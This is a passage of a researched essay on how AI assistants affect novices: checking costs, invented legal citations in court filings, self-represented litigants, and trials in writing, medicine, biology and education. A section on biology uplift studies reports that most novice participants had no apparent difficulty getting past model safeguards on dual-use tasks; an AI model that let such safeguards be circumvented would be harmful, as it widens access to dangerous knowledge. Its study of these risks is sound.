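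The assistants had been improving. In a BBC study published in February 2025, 51 per cent of answers to the BBC's questions had significant problems, compared with 37 per cent in the later study, according to ASIS International. All these figures predate the current models by more than a year. The EBU wanted to repeat the research regularly, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Forum AI audited election answers in 2026, but its headline figure counts factual errors, so it can't show whether links have become more reliable.

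### Who opens the links

Few people open the links in AI search summaries. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on about 1 per cent of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of visits when there was a summary and on 15 per cent when there wasn't. Some of that difference may come from the searches themselves, since Google shows summaries more often for some questions than for others. People may also be more willing to check an assistant's answer about an eviction than a summary about the height of a mountain. But a link helps only the readers who open it, and it may give the others unwarranted confidence.

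### What checking costs

An expert can check many answers from memory. A gravitational-wave physicist knows at once that a neutron star can't weigh as much as ten suns, and a housing lawyer would notice a deadline that belongs to a different court. A layperson has to redo the research by finding the rule, working out whether it applies to her, and checking that it is still current. Even if she finds the right page, she may not notice that the answer contradicts it.

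Let *q* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile on average if *qdL* is greater than *c*.

Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and acting on a wrong one causes 40 hours of trouble. A lawyer who needs six minutes to check an answer and catches nine errors in ten avoids an average of 3.6 hours of trouble per answer (0.1 × 0.9 × 40). A layperson who needs three hours and catches half the errors avoids only two hours, so checking takes her more time than it saves.

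If the model improves until only one answer in 100 is wrong, the lawyer's six-minute check still saves about 22 minutes, but the layperson's three-hour check saves only 12. Leaving links unopened can therefore be sensible, and it becomes more so as models improve, although people are then less likely to notice the remaining errors. The tenant has more at stake because she could lose her home. With one answer in ten wrong, a three-hour check is worthwhile once an error would cause more than 60 hours of trouble. She can also check more easily than most people, by asking the court office to confirm the date.

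### Four kinds of legal mistake

Law is a good field for seeing what checking catches because lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. Most of these decisions are public, and the judge and the other side both have reasons to look them up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) sorts AI's legal mistakes by what it takes to find them. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes American court records and builds some of the checking tools.

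| Mistake | What catches it | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Looking up the citation | Anyone, free |
| The case is real but does not support the point | Reading the case carefully | Someone who can follow a judgment |
| A later court overturned the case | A citator, which tracks what later courts did with a decision | Mostly paying subscribers |
| The argument gives away a point or drops a strong one | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Someone with a lawyer |

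The Free Law Project's free lookup tool draws on more than 18 million citations, so citations to nonexistent cases are easy to catch. But Hicks points out that finding a case doesn't establish that it supports the argument, so someone who confirms that all her citations exist may feel safer than she should.

Professionals, too, can check only what is easy to check. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, although the cases did. He submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

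Some legal answers can't be checked against a single document. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) gave four models an invented Czech divorce case and asked how the parents should divide their time with the children. The models gave different answers on the same facts, and some seemed to treat mothers and fathers differently. A parent could not have looked up which answer was right, because a Czech judge weighs the circumstances of each family.

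### Invented cases in court

In 2023 a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a database of such incidents. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on material invented by AI, and generally leaves out mere accusations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 by late November 2026. A separate British tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

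Most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, though Hicks counts more than 800 that involve lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports 1,058 cases in the United States alone by the start of June, about 60 per cent of them from people without lawyers.

One of these is *Bartholomew v. Public Utility Commission of Oregon*. A person without a lawyer asked the Oregon Court of Appeals to review a decision by the state's utility regulator, and cited three cases that did not exist. On 6 April 2026 the court dismissed the request because of the invented citations. A week earlier, in *Ford v. Sherwin-Williams*, a federal court in Kansas only warned a plaintiff without a lawyer whose filing also contained invented legal authority.

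For people without lawyers, mild outcomes are more common than dismissals. The database lists 35 decisions about them between 31 March and 8 April 2026. In 25, the court issued a warning or a reprimand, or imposed no recorded penalty. In four, the court dismissed the case or an appeal court upheld a dismissal. Lawyers can face much heavier penalties. In an Alabama case from the same period, the court ordered a lawyer to pay $35,603 and barred the lawyer from continuing in the case.

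About 635 of the American decisions involved people without lawyers. Such people took part in about 100,000 new federal cases in the three fiscal years to September 2025, according to figures in Shah and Levy (2026), *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. Even if all 635 decisions came from those cases, they would make up less than 1 per cent of them. If only one in seven of those people had used AI, the decisions would make up between 4 and 5 per cent of the cases involving AI users. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

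The true number is higher because the data cover only what judges notice and write about, as National Magazine points out. The magazine also describes a Quebec decision whose own reasons appear to cite cases that do not exist, though nobody has established that AI was responsible.

The count fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, which is plausible, especially as the number of filings written with AI seems to have grown over the same period. Judges may also have become less likely to write about a familiar problem. Invented cases are the easiest mistake to catch, so a fall in them is weak evidence about the other three mistakes in the table.

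Search does not always prevent even that mistake. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a *Guardian* report that a senior British prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The reference reportedly came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. The prosecutor had the training to check the citation and, presumably, access to a law library.

### Tools made for lawyers

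Legal publishers sell assistants that retrieve documents from the publishers' own collections of cases and commentary, which should reduce the risk of retrieving a wrong or unreliable page. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of tools available in 2024, Magesh and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4 without retrieval. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or if its source didn't support it, so the figures include many answers with real citations.

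Those products have changed since, and newer research looks at whole documents. Hicks describes a test of AI-written briefs by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions courts had set aside. Hicks gives no error rate to compare with the 2024 figures, but the test shows that the harder mistakes persist.

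Charlotin's database lists CoCounsel, an assistant from Thomson Reuters, as the tool in two decisions from spring 2026. In *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, the filing contained an invented case, a misdescribed one and an overturned one, and the lawyer had to pay $55,597. In *United States v. Farris*, an appeals court removed the lawyer from the case without pay. These decisions can't be used to estimate how often the tool fails, since nobody reports the filings it got right. They do show that lawyers who use a specialist product still need to read the cases.

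### More people in court without lawyers

The benefits of AI are less visible in such databases, because courts don't write decisions about people who used an assistant and got everything right. Shah and Levy used a broader set of records, covering more than 4.5 million federal civil cases. They found that the share with at least one party without a lawyer stayed at about 11 per cent for two decades, then rose to 14.5 per cent in fiscal 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

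Nearly all of the increase came from people bringing cases, and it was concentrated in fields such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of the facts. The share hardly moved in technical fields such as patents. Cases brought by lawyers did not decline, so there is little sign that people were dismissing their lawyers in large numbers. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that employment suits by people without lawyers rose by 49 per cent in 2025.

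To find out whether AI was writing the complaints, Shah and Levy ran a detector on 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and probably overrepresents them.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that other causes could explain the increase. Household debt rose after 2021, and people who can't pay a credit card bill can't afford a lawyer either. In 2025 the federal government cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which left more people to sue for themselves. The debt argument is weak, because people who fall behind on debts mostly become defendants, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. The enforcement argument is better and could explain part of the jump in 2025, but it can't explain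 the rise in 2024. AI is probably a large part of the cause, although Shah and Levy acknowledge that their data can't prove it.

### Whether they do any better

Shah and Levy also compared how cases ended, using only those that finished within 180 days so that recent cases would be comparable with older ones.

| Outcome for people without lawyers | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
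| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

Shah and Levy read this as little change. *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* stresses that losses fell and settlements rose. Both readings are fair, but the numbers of cases matter more for access than these percentages. Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, or roughly five additional dismissals for every two additional settlements. A settlement usually gives the person something, while someone whose case is dismissed can lose the $405 filing fee and months of effort, though some people may value having had a hearing.

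Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared complaints that seemed to be AI-written with others. He flagged those with unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and many words typical of AI writing. The flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, against 4.4 for the rest, yet judges dismissed 61 per cent of them, compared with 54 per cent of the rest. The flagged complaints also had a slightly lower win rate, but only 47 of them had ended in a clear judgment, too few to support a conclusion.

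This doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse. Some people with weak claims may have sued only because an assistant made it easy, and their complaints would lower the average even if the assistant improved every one of them. Cohen-Sasson found that 79 per cent of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in his data before, compared with 70 per cent of the others, so AI seems to bring new people to court.

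They may not be the poorest people, however. Among all federal plaintiffs without lawyers, the share who had the filing fee waived because they couldn't afford it fell from 42 to 36 per cent. Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting from effective access, meaning a real chance of a remedy, and his evidence is much stronger for access to drafting.

More filings also affect other people waiting for the courts. Cases without lawyers did not take longer to finish, but by mid-2025 they were producing 158 per cent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Each entry is a motion, response or order that somebody has to deal with. In 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, Levy calls the net social benefit an open question, since more people may gain access to the courts while the backlog grows.

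Federal data include little about the tenant, who is a defendant in a local court. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025) reports that Americans file 20 million civil cases a year, and that in three quarters of them at least one side has no lawyer. Many defendants in eviction and debt cases lose by default because they never turn up. An assistant that persuaded them to file a reply could help a great deal, even if the reply was mediocre. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of the 2026 civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection. But that figure covers the people who sue, so it doesn't show how many defendants replied who wouldn't have done so without AI.

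### Who has to do the checking

Courts have mostly responded by making the person who files a document responsible for it. In standing order 26-01, the federal court in Kansas warns of penalties for invented or incorrect legal authority. Many federal courts also require lawyers to certify whether they used AI. TechSpot reports that in January 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, said accuracy and honesty still matter when someone has no lawyer.

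Such rules are reasonable for lawyers, who can check easily and have a duty to, but even among lawyers they have had limited success. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that invented citations kept appearing despite standing orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Courts can use a rule to punish people without lawyers for failing to check, but the rule doesn't give them the knowledge they need to do it. It may still help if it includes an instruction to look up each case, the one check they can do for free.

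Having a lawyer check the assistant's work avoids this difficulty. Stanford Law School's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* describes a Tennessee clinic where volunteer lawyers help people clear their criminal records. With AI, the volunteers filled out paperwork in minutes instead of an hour and used the extra time to talk to clients. This is one example with no comparison group, and the number of volunteers limits how many people the approach can serve.

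Lawmakers could instead forbid assistants to give legal advice, using the laws that already stop unqualified people from practising. ABA Journal's *We should focus on—and invest in—AI that serves people without lawyers* argues against this and proposes that courts offer their own AI help through their websites and kiosks. An assistant that answered only from a court's current rules and forms would be less likely to give the tenant another state's deadline. It could still misstate a current rule, but the court could test it on tenants' most common questions, which would take far less work than leaving each tenant to check her own answer.

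## Whether assistance gives novices understanding and skill

A court's own assistant might help the tenant file a good reply without teaching her anything about housing law. The reply is enough to meet the deadline, but she will have to explain her case herself at the hearing, and another notice next year may raise a different problem.

Researchers who study novices measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: how well a novice works with the assistant, how much she still knows and understands afterwards, and whether she can do a new task without help. An assistant can improve her work while leaving her understanding and her ability to work alone unchanged or worse.

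### Who gains most while the assistant is there

In the best-known early experiments, weaker workers gained most. Noy and Zhang (2023) studied 444 college-educated professionals and gave some of them ChatGPT. Those given ChatGPT wrote faster and better, and those who had started out worse gained more. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30 to 34 per cent, while the most experienced hardly improved.

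Everyone in those studies already had the education or the job that the work required. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked a wider range of people, 1,174 adults in Argentina, to read several documents about a business problem and write to their boss with a diagnosis and a solution. Without AI, the more educated participants outscored the less educated by 0.55 standard deviations. With an assistant built on GPT-4.1, both groups did much better and the gap shrank by about three quarters, to 0.14. That supports Autor's hope that AI can let people with less training do more demanding work, at least when they are given all the information they need.

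Cruces and colleagues summarise a field experiment by Otis and colleagues that gave business owners in Kenya access to an AI business adviser. Access had no significant average effect on revenue or profit. It helped owners whose businesses had been doing well and hurt those whose businesses had been doing badly.

The same advice can help one owner and harm another. In a hypothetical example, the assistant gives two owners the same ten ideas, of which five would each raise profit by 10 and five would each lower it by 10. The owner who picks four good ideas and one bad one gains 30, while the owner who picks two good ideas and three bad ones loses 10.

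*Verified, not generated* (2026) calls the work of sorting good output from bad the "judgement burden". It predicts that AI study material will mostly help stronger students if students have to judge it themselves, and will help weaker ones if a tutor checks it first. This fits the Kenyan result. It also fits the Argentine one if we assume, as seems reasonable, that most adults can tell whether a business email answers the question. The idea is harder to apply in advance because nobody has a good measure of how much judgement a task requires.

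### Planning and writing articles at IG

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at IG, a British financial technology firm, that compared three groups of staff. The first regularly wrote articles for the firm's website. The second were marketing specialists, who knew roughly what the writers did, and the third were software developers and data scientists, who did unrelated work. Everyone planned an article and then wrote it, some with the firm's AI tool and some without. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports the scores, from 1 to 5, that IG executives gave the 78 participants.

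| Group | Plan, without AI | Plan, with AI | Article, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web writers | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Developers and data scientists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

With AI, all three groups planned about equally well, and better than the writers did without it. The marketing specialists also caught up with the writers on the article itself, but the developers and data scientists did not. AI made no difference to their articles, which scored 3.42 without it.

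The two published explanations for this differ. According to Harvard Business Review, many of the technologists copied and pasted the tool's suggestions because they could not judge them. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’*, describe technologists who made the text worse by editing it. They shortened articles that needed length to rank well in search engines, and cut sales language whose purpose they didn't see. One data scientist admitted to having "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" Both probably happened, but they call for different remedies. A better tool would help people who pasted in poor drafts, while those who made a draft worse by editing it would have done better to leave it alone.

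The 78 participants were spread over six combinations of group and tool, so each average comes from about 13 people. The gap of 0.04 between the writers and the marketing specialists is therefore too small to be meaningful, and the developers' larger gap is also uncertain. The experiment covered only one kind of writing at one firm. Candelon and Bojinov expect that the point at which AI stops helping will shift as models improve.

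### Medical students with complete cases

Medical students are closer to a doctor's work than IG's developers were to a web writer's, and an assistant helped them a great deal. In a trial at Marburg University in Germany, 68 students diagnosed three written cases in rheumatology, which covers diseases of the joints and the immune system. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) report in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* that students with GPT-4o named the right diagnosis first in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.4 per cent for those who used only search engines and medical websites.

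GPT-4o was also one of the models in the Oxford trial, where members of the public were worse at naming a relevant condition with an assistant than without one. The two trials are compatible because Roemer and colleagues removed most of the difficulties that the Oxford participants had. They supplied a standard prompt and told students to enter the whole case, and anyone who left something out had to do it again. The model then listed five possible diagnoses, and the students, who had several years of medical training, chose among them. The students did slightly better than the model alone, which was right 71.6 per cent of the time.

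The average depends heavily on one rare disease, which 85 per cent of the students with the model identified and none of the others did. The model made students less accurate on a case of rheumatoid arthritis. Of those who had the model, 73.5 per cent had the right answer before consulting it and 52.9 per cent afterwards, because it usually suggested a juvenile form of arthritis instead. Two students who had the right answer asked the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease, and kept their diagnosis. A patient probably would not know enough to ask that question.

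The trial measured how well students diagnosed with the model available. It does not show whether they became better at rheumatology.

### Biology at the bench and on a screen

Two 2026 studies tested whether language models enable novices to do specialist work in biology, and their results seem to be opposite. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 people with very little laboratory experience in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They had goals but no instructions or teachers. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

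That is weak evidence that the models were useless, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps, and 69 per cent of its members learned to keep cells growing, compared with 55 per cent of the others. The models most likely gave some modest help. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.74 to 2.6.

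In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer. Their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with the internet alone to more than 17 per cent with language models. The paper's headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate", is a ratio of odds, and the share of right answers rose by a slightly smaller factor. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores.

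The comparison with experts is limited because the experts had no language model and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices' scores on those tests came from just ten people. The models also often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On two of the tests, the models alone scored 49 and 61 per cent, while novices using them scored 25 and 42 per cent.

The kind of task explains the difference in results much better than the age of the models, since both studies used models from mid-2025. On a written test, a novice can submit the model's answer directly, but in a laboratory she has to carry out the instructions by hand, keep everything sterile, and notice when cells look unhealthy. These skills rely on tacit knowledge, and both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube more helpful than any language model, presumably because a video shows what the movements look like.

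Tacit knowledge is only part of the explanation. On one laboratory task the models often recommended the wrong materials, a factual error that novices could not catch. More than half of the people who had neither a model nor a teacher still learned to grow cells, a skill the researchers had expected to depend on a mentor. Collins is right that people rarely learn such skills from reading alone, but videos and repeated attempts can sometimes replace an experienced colleague.

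Models may help novices largely by finding the relevant knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper for one long computer task, people with models did no better than people without them. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task.

The age of the models matters more when applying either study's results to the present. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, and people have become more used to working with them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

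### Knowledge that people can misuse

Researchers ran both biology studies because some of the knowledge that helps people develop medicines could also help someone cause harm, and an assistant that widens access to expertise widens access to that knowledge too. Zhang and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than if those participants had reported having no difficulty, but the figure is still worrying.

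The average gain is the right measure for most of the uses in earlier sections, but it is a poor measure of the risk from dangerous biology. If an assistant makes a million tenants slightly more likely to answer an eviction notice, the benefit is the sum of many small improvements. Almost everyone who learns about dangerous biology will do no harm with it, and the risk comes from a very small number of people. A modest increase in what novices can do could therefore matter a great deal, even though practical skill was still a serious barrier in the laboratory trial.

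Developers can restrict such subjects with little harm to the public, since hardly anyone asking about a rash or a pension needs them. The restrictions mainly hinder biology students and researchers, whose legitimate questions can look much like dangerous ones.

### Learning from a summary and learning from search

In seven experiments with 10,462 participants, the marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared learning about a subject from an assistant's summaries with learning from web pages. They concluded that summaries lead to shallower knowledge, according to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025).

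In most of the experiments, Melumad writes in Stuff, people used either a language model or an ordinary Google search to learn about a subject, such as how to grow a vegetable garden. They could take as long as they liked, and then wrote advice to a friend. Those who had used a model felt that they had learned less and put less effort into the advice, which was shorter and more generic and contained fewer facts. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 readers, who did not know how the writers had done their research, found the advice based on models less helpful and were less willing to follow it.

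The difference remained when Melumad and Yun gave both groups the same facts, so less varied information from the model can't be the only cause. They think people learn more when they have to choose pages, compare them and combine what they find. In another experiment they added web links to the model's answers, but people who had already read the summary had little motivation to open them. People also rarely click the links in Google's AI summaries.

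The experiments may overstate the difference for people who care about the subject. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. Short advice can reflect low effort as well as shallow knowledge. Someone about to plant their own garden would probably ask more questions.

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found that researching political subjects with a chatbot raised people's knowledge about as much as using a search engine did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the study. It first tested 2,858 people's beliefs about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, using a mix of true and false claims. Participants then researched two of these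 subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine.

The two results can both be right because they measure different things. A person can judge whether a claim is true if she recognises it and recalls which way the evidence pointed, and a good summary is enough for that. Writing useful advice also requires her to remember details and organise them without cues. An assistant may therefore be as good as a search if the tenant wants to know whether her landlord's claim about the law is true. If she has to explain her defence to a judge, reading the court's own guide and making notes may prepare her better.

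### When students use assistants to learn

Education trials usually test people after taking the assistant away, so they come closer to measuring learning. Their results range from clear harm to clear benefit, depending in large part on whether students had the assistant explain the work or do it.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of use in secondary-school mathematics. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) reports that students practised with an ordinary assistant, with a version that teachers had helped to design, or without AI. Both versions helped during practice. In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary assistant did worse than those who had practised without AI. The teachers' version, which gave hints instead of solutions, largely prevented that loss, but its users did no better than the group without AI.

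In a trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025), university physics students learned more in the short term from a carefully designed AI tutor than from a class built around active exercises. This is a demanding comparison, since many students' usual alternative is a lecture or a textbook.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of an AI tutor that Google and the education company Eedi ran with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. Pupils who got a mathematics question wrong received a hint written in advance, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with Google's model in which a human tutor checked every message before the pupil saw it. The table shows how often pupils were right on their second attempt and on the first question of the next topic.

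| Help received | Second attempt | Next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| AI tutor with human supervision | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Help from either kind of tutor improved pupils' results a lot on the question they were working on, but much less on the next topic. An evaluation that stopped at the second attempt at the question would have greatly exaggerated what pupils learned. The AI tutor's 5.5-point lead over human tutors could be due to chance, and Google had a stake in the result.

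The supervisors found only five factual errors in the 3,617 messages the model drafted, and sent about three quarters of the messages with almost no change. They most often stepped in because the model's questions were exasperating the pupil. One tutor described a child who had got the answer, knew why, and just wanted to leave. A pupil at home could close the window or switch to an assistant that gives the answer straight away.

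### Why students with the same chatbot learn different amounts

Most students don't use a specially designed tutor. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool, and most of those who did used ordinary ChatGPT. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56 per cent. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, a difference that could be due to chance.

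Students in the AI group broke the test rules more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this cheating accounts for about a fifth of the immediate gain. Nobody broke the rules in the later session.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found by contrast that people did worse on their own after using an assistant. In their largest experiment on fractions, people worked through 11 problems with or without an assistant, then did three more alone. Those who had used the assistant solved 71 per cent of the last three, and the others solved 77 per cent. In an earlier version, the gap was much wider (57 against 74 per cent), but the researchers had screened out weak participants in a way that probably favoured the group without AI. People who lost the assistant also skipped more problems, although that difference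 was not statistically significant in the largest experiment.

Participants in the two studies had different reasons to learn. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them according to how well they did. Liu and colleagues paid a fixed amount, told people there was no penalty for wrong answers, and gave the assistant every solution, then removed the assistant without warning. Typing "answer?" and moving on was sensible in those conditions. Some of the fall in performance may also reflect annoyance at losing the tool rather than a lack of practice.

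How people used the assistant mattered in both studies. In the experiment on fractions, those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had an assistant. The few who had the assistant but didn't use it solved 89 per cent, which suggests that more able or more determined people chose to use it less. The groups had done about equally well on a pretest, but it had only three short problems and so was a crude measure of ability.

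In the undergraduate study, students who had AI do the work wrote much better essays than the control group in the first session. A week later, when they had to write alone, that advantage had disappeared. Only six or seven students used AI this way, so the finding would be weak evidence on its own, but experiments that steer students towards one kind of use support it. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, students scored higher on later tests when the design pushed them to work with the AI instead of handing the task over. Written guidance alone was less dependable. In one trial, it led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores.

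The time students spend on the work also matters. The undergraduates had little else to do in the laboratory, so they used nearly the full 35 minutes whether or not they had AI. At home, many students use AI to finish sooner. In a study of Chinese secondary students that Contractor and Reyes describe, the loss in exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long as their classmates got the same scores.

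Across 14 other experiments, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests without AI, about two thirds of the usual gain from structured human tutoring. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 trials of learning aids based on language models and found a larger average gain of 0.53 standard deviations, but rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Results varied so much that the next trial could plausibly find anything from serious harm to a very large benefit.

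Students who had not been allowed to use AI overestimated how much it would have helped them. On average, they guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 points, more than six times the gain Contractor and Reyes measured. Students who had been allowed to use it guessed 3 points, which was about right.

### Doing new work alone

Remembering a subject for a week is easier than doing a new task in it without help. In the Argentine experiment, Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away after the business task and asked people to explain the cause of the problem they had just solved and recall some details. Less educated participants who had used AI did slightly better than those who had not, by 0.17 standard deviations, so they had taken in some of what the assistant wrote. Unassisted scores were clearly higher only among people who had both used the assistant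 heavily and worked hard on the task themselves. The experiment did not test whether participants could solve a second problem alone.

Studies of programmers come closer to testing whether assistance gives novices understanding and skill. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on a later test taken without AI. Those who asked the assistant to explain its code did better than those who only had it write the code.

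*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Among ordinary users, slower improvement was associated with a pattern in their practice records that the study links to AI. There was no such association among members of teams for two elite contests, possibly because these contests select people who use AI to practise more effectively rather than to avoid practice. The study can't establish that AI slowed improvement, because people who were losing interest may have turned to AI.

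Experience seems to help people learn from an assistant's work. In a trial registered as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, junior and senior lawyers drafted parts of patents and criticised existing drafts, with and without AI. Contractor and Reyes report that using the AI improved the senior lawyers' later work without it, but not the juniors'. A senior lawyer can probably see why a clause in the AI's draft is better than her own, while a junior may copy the clause without noticing what it does. If this holds in other professions, novices will learn less from using AI than experts will.

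### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

People who rely on an assistant may lose skills they already have or fail to learn new ones. Most of the experiments study the failure to learn. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier evidence of experienced people losing skills was mostly correlational. Their own sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, so a participant who skipped practice missed a little learning, but it would be an exaggeration to say that she lost a skill.

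Easy access may make the problem worse. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) let people request help with logic puzzles at different costs. People asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Some of them may have asked because they were already struggling. Still, making assistants free and instant to spread expertise may also lead the people it brings in to practise less.

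For much of what the public asks, it hardly matters whether novices gain expertise. A tenant who receives one eviction notice in her life doesn't need to become a housing lawyer, just as a patient doesn't need to become a cardiologist. Hardwig's argument for relying on experts applies to her as much as it did before AI. But she does need enough understanding to follow the advice and to notice if her circumstances change.

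Trainees are in a different position, because other people will later depend on their judgement. In an interview with Harvard Business Review, Olga Pirog, who formerly ran data and AI at IG, worried that companies will hire only experts to edit what AI writes and stop training beginners. "You cannot develop taste or judgment without doing the work," she said. She also thinks trainees could skip some repetitive drafting if firms taught them directly what makes an article good. The IG experiment didn't test that idea, since nobody measured whether the marketing specialists could write better articles afterwards without AI.

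Employers may be slow to notice a loss of skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that company data on AI use show how people apply their existing skills, but not whether they are forming new ones. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. If a housing charity gave its trainee advisers an assistant, it would soon see them answering more tenants' letters. It might take years to find out whether they had also learned which defences a judge will listen to, because they would always write with the assistant's help.

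## Effects on public opinion and the supply of knowledge

Trainees who all learn from one assistant may also come to think alike, and so could the public. More than a billion people now put their questions to a handful of models. If those models give similar answers about vaccines, rent control or a war, they can change what a whole society believes. They can also change how much people write, which affects how much material later models can learn from.

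### Why assistants may favour experts

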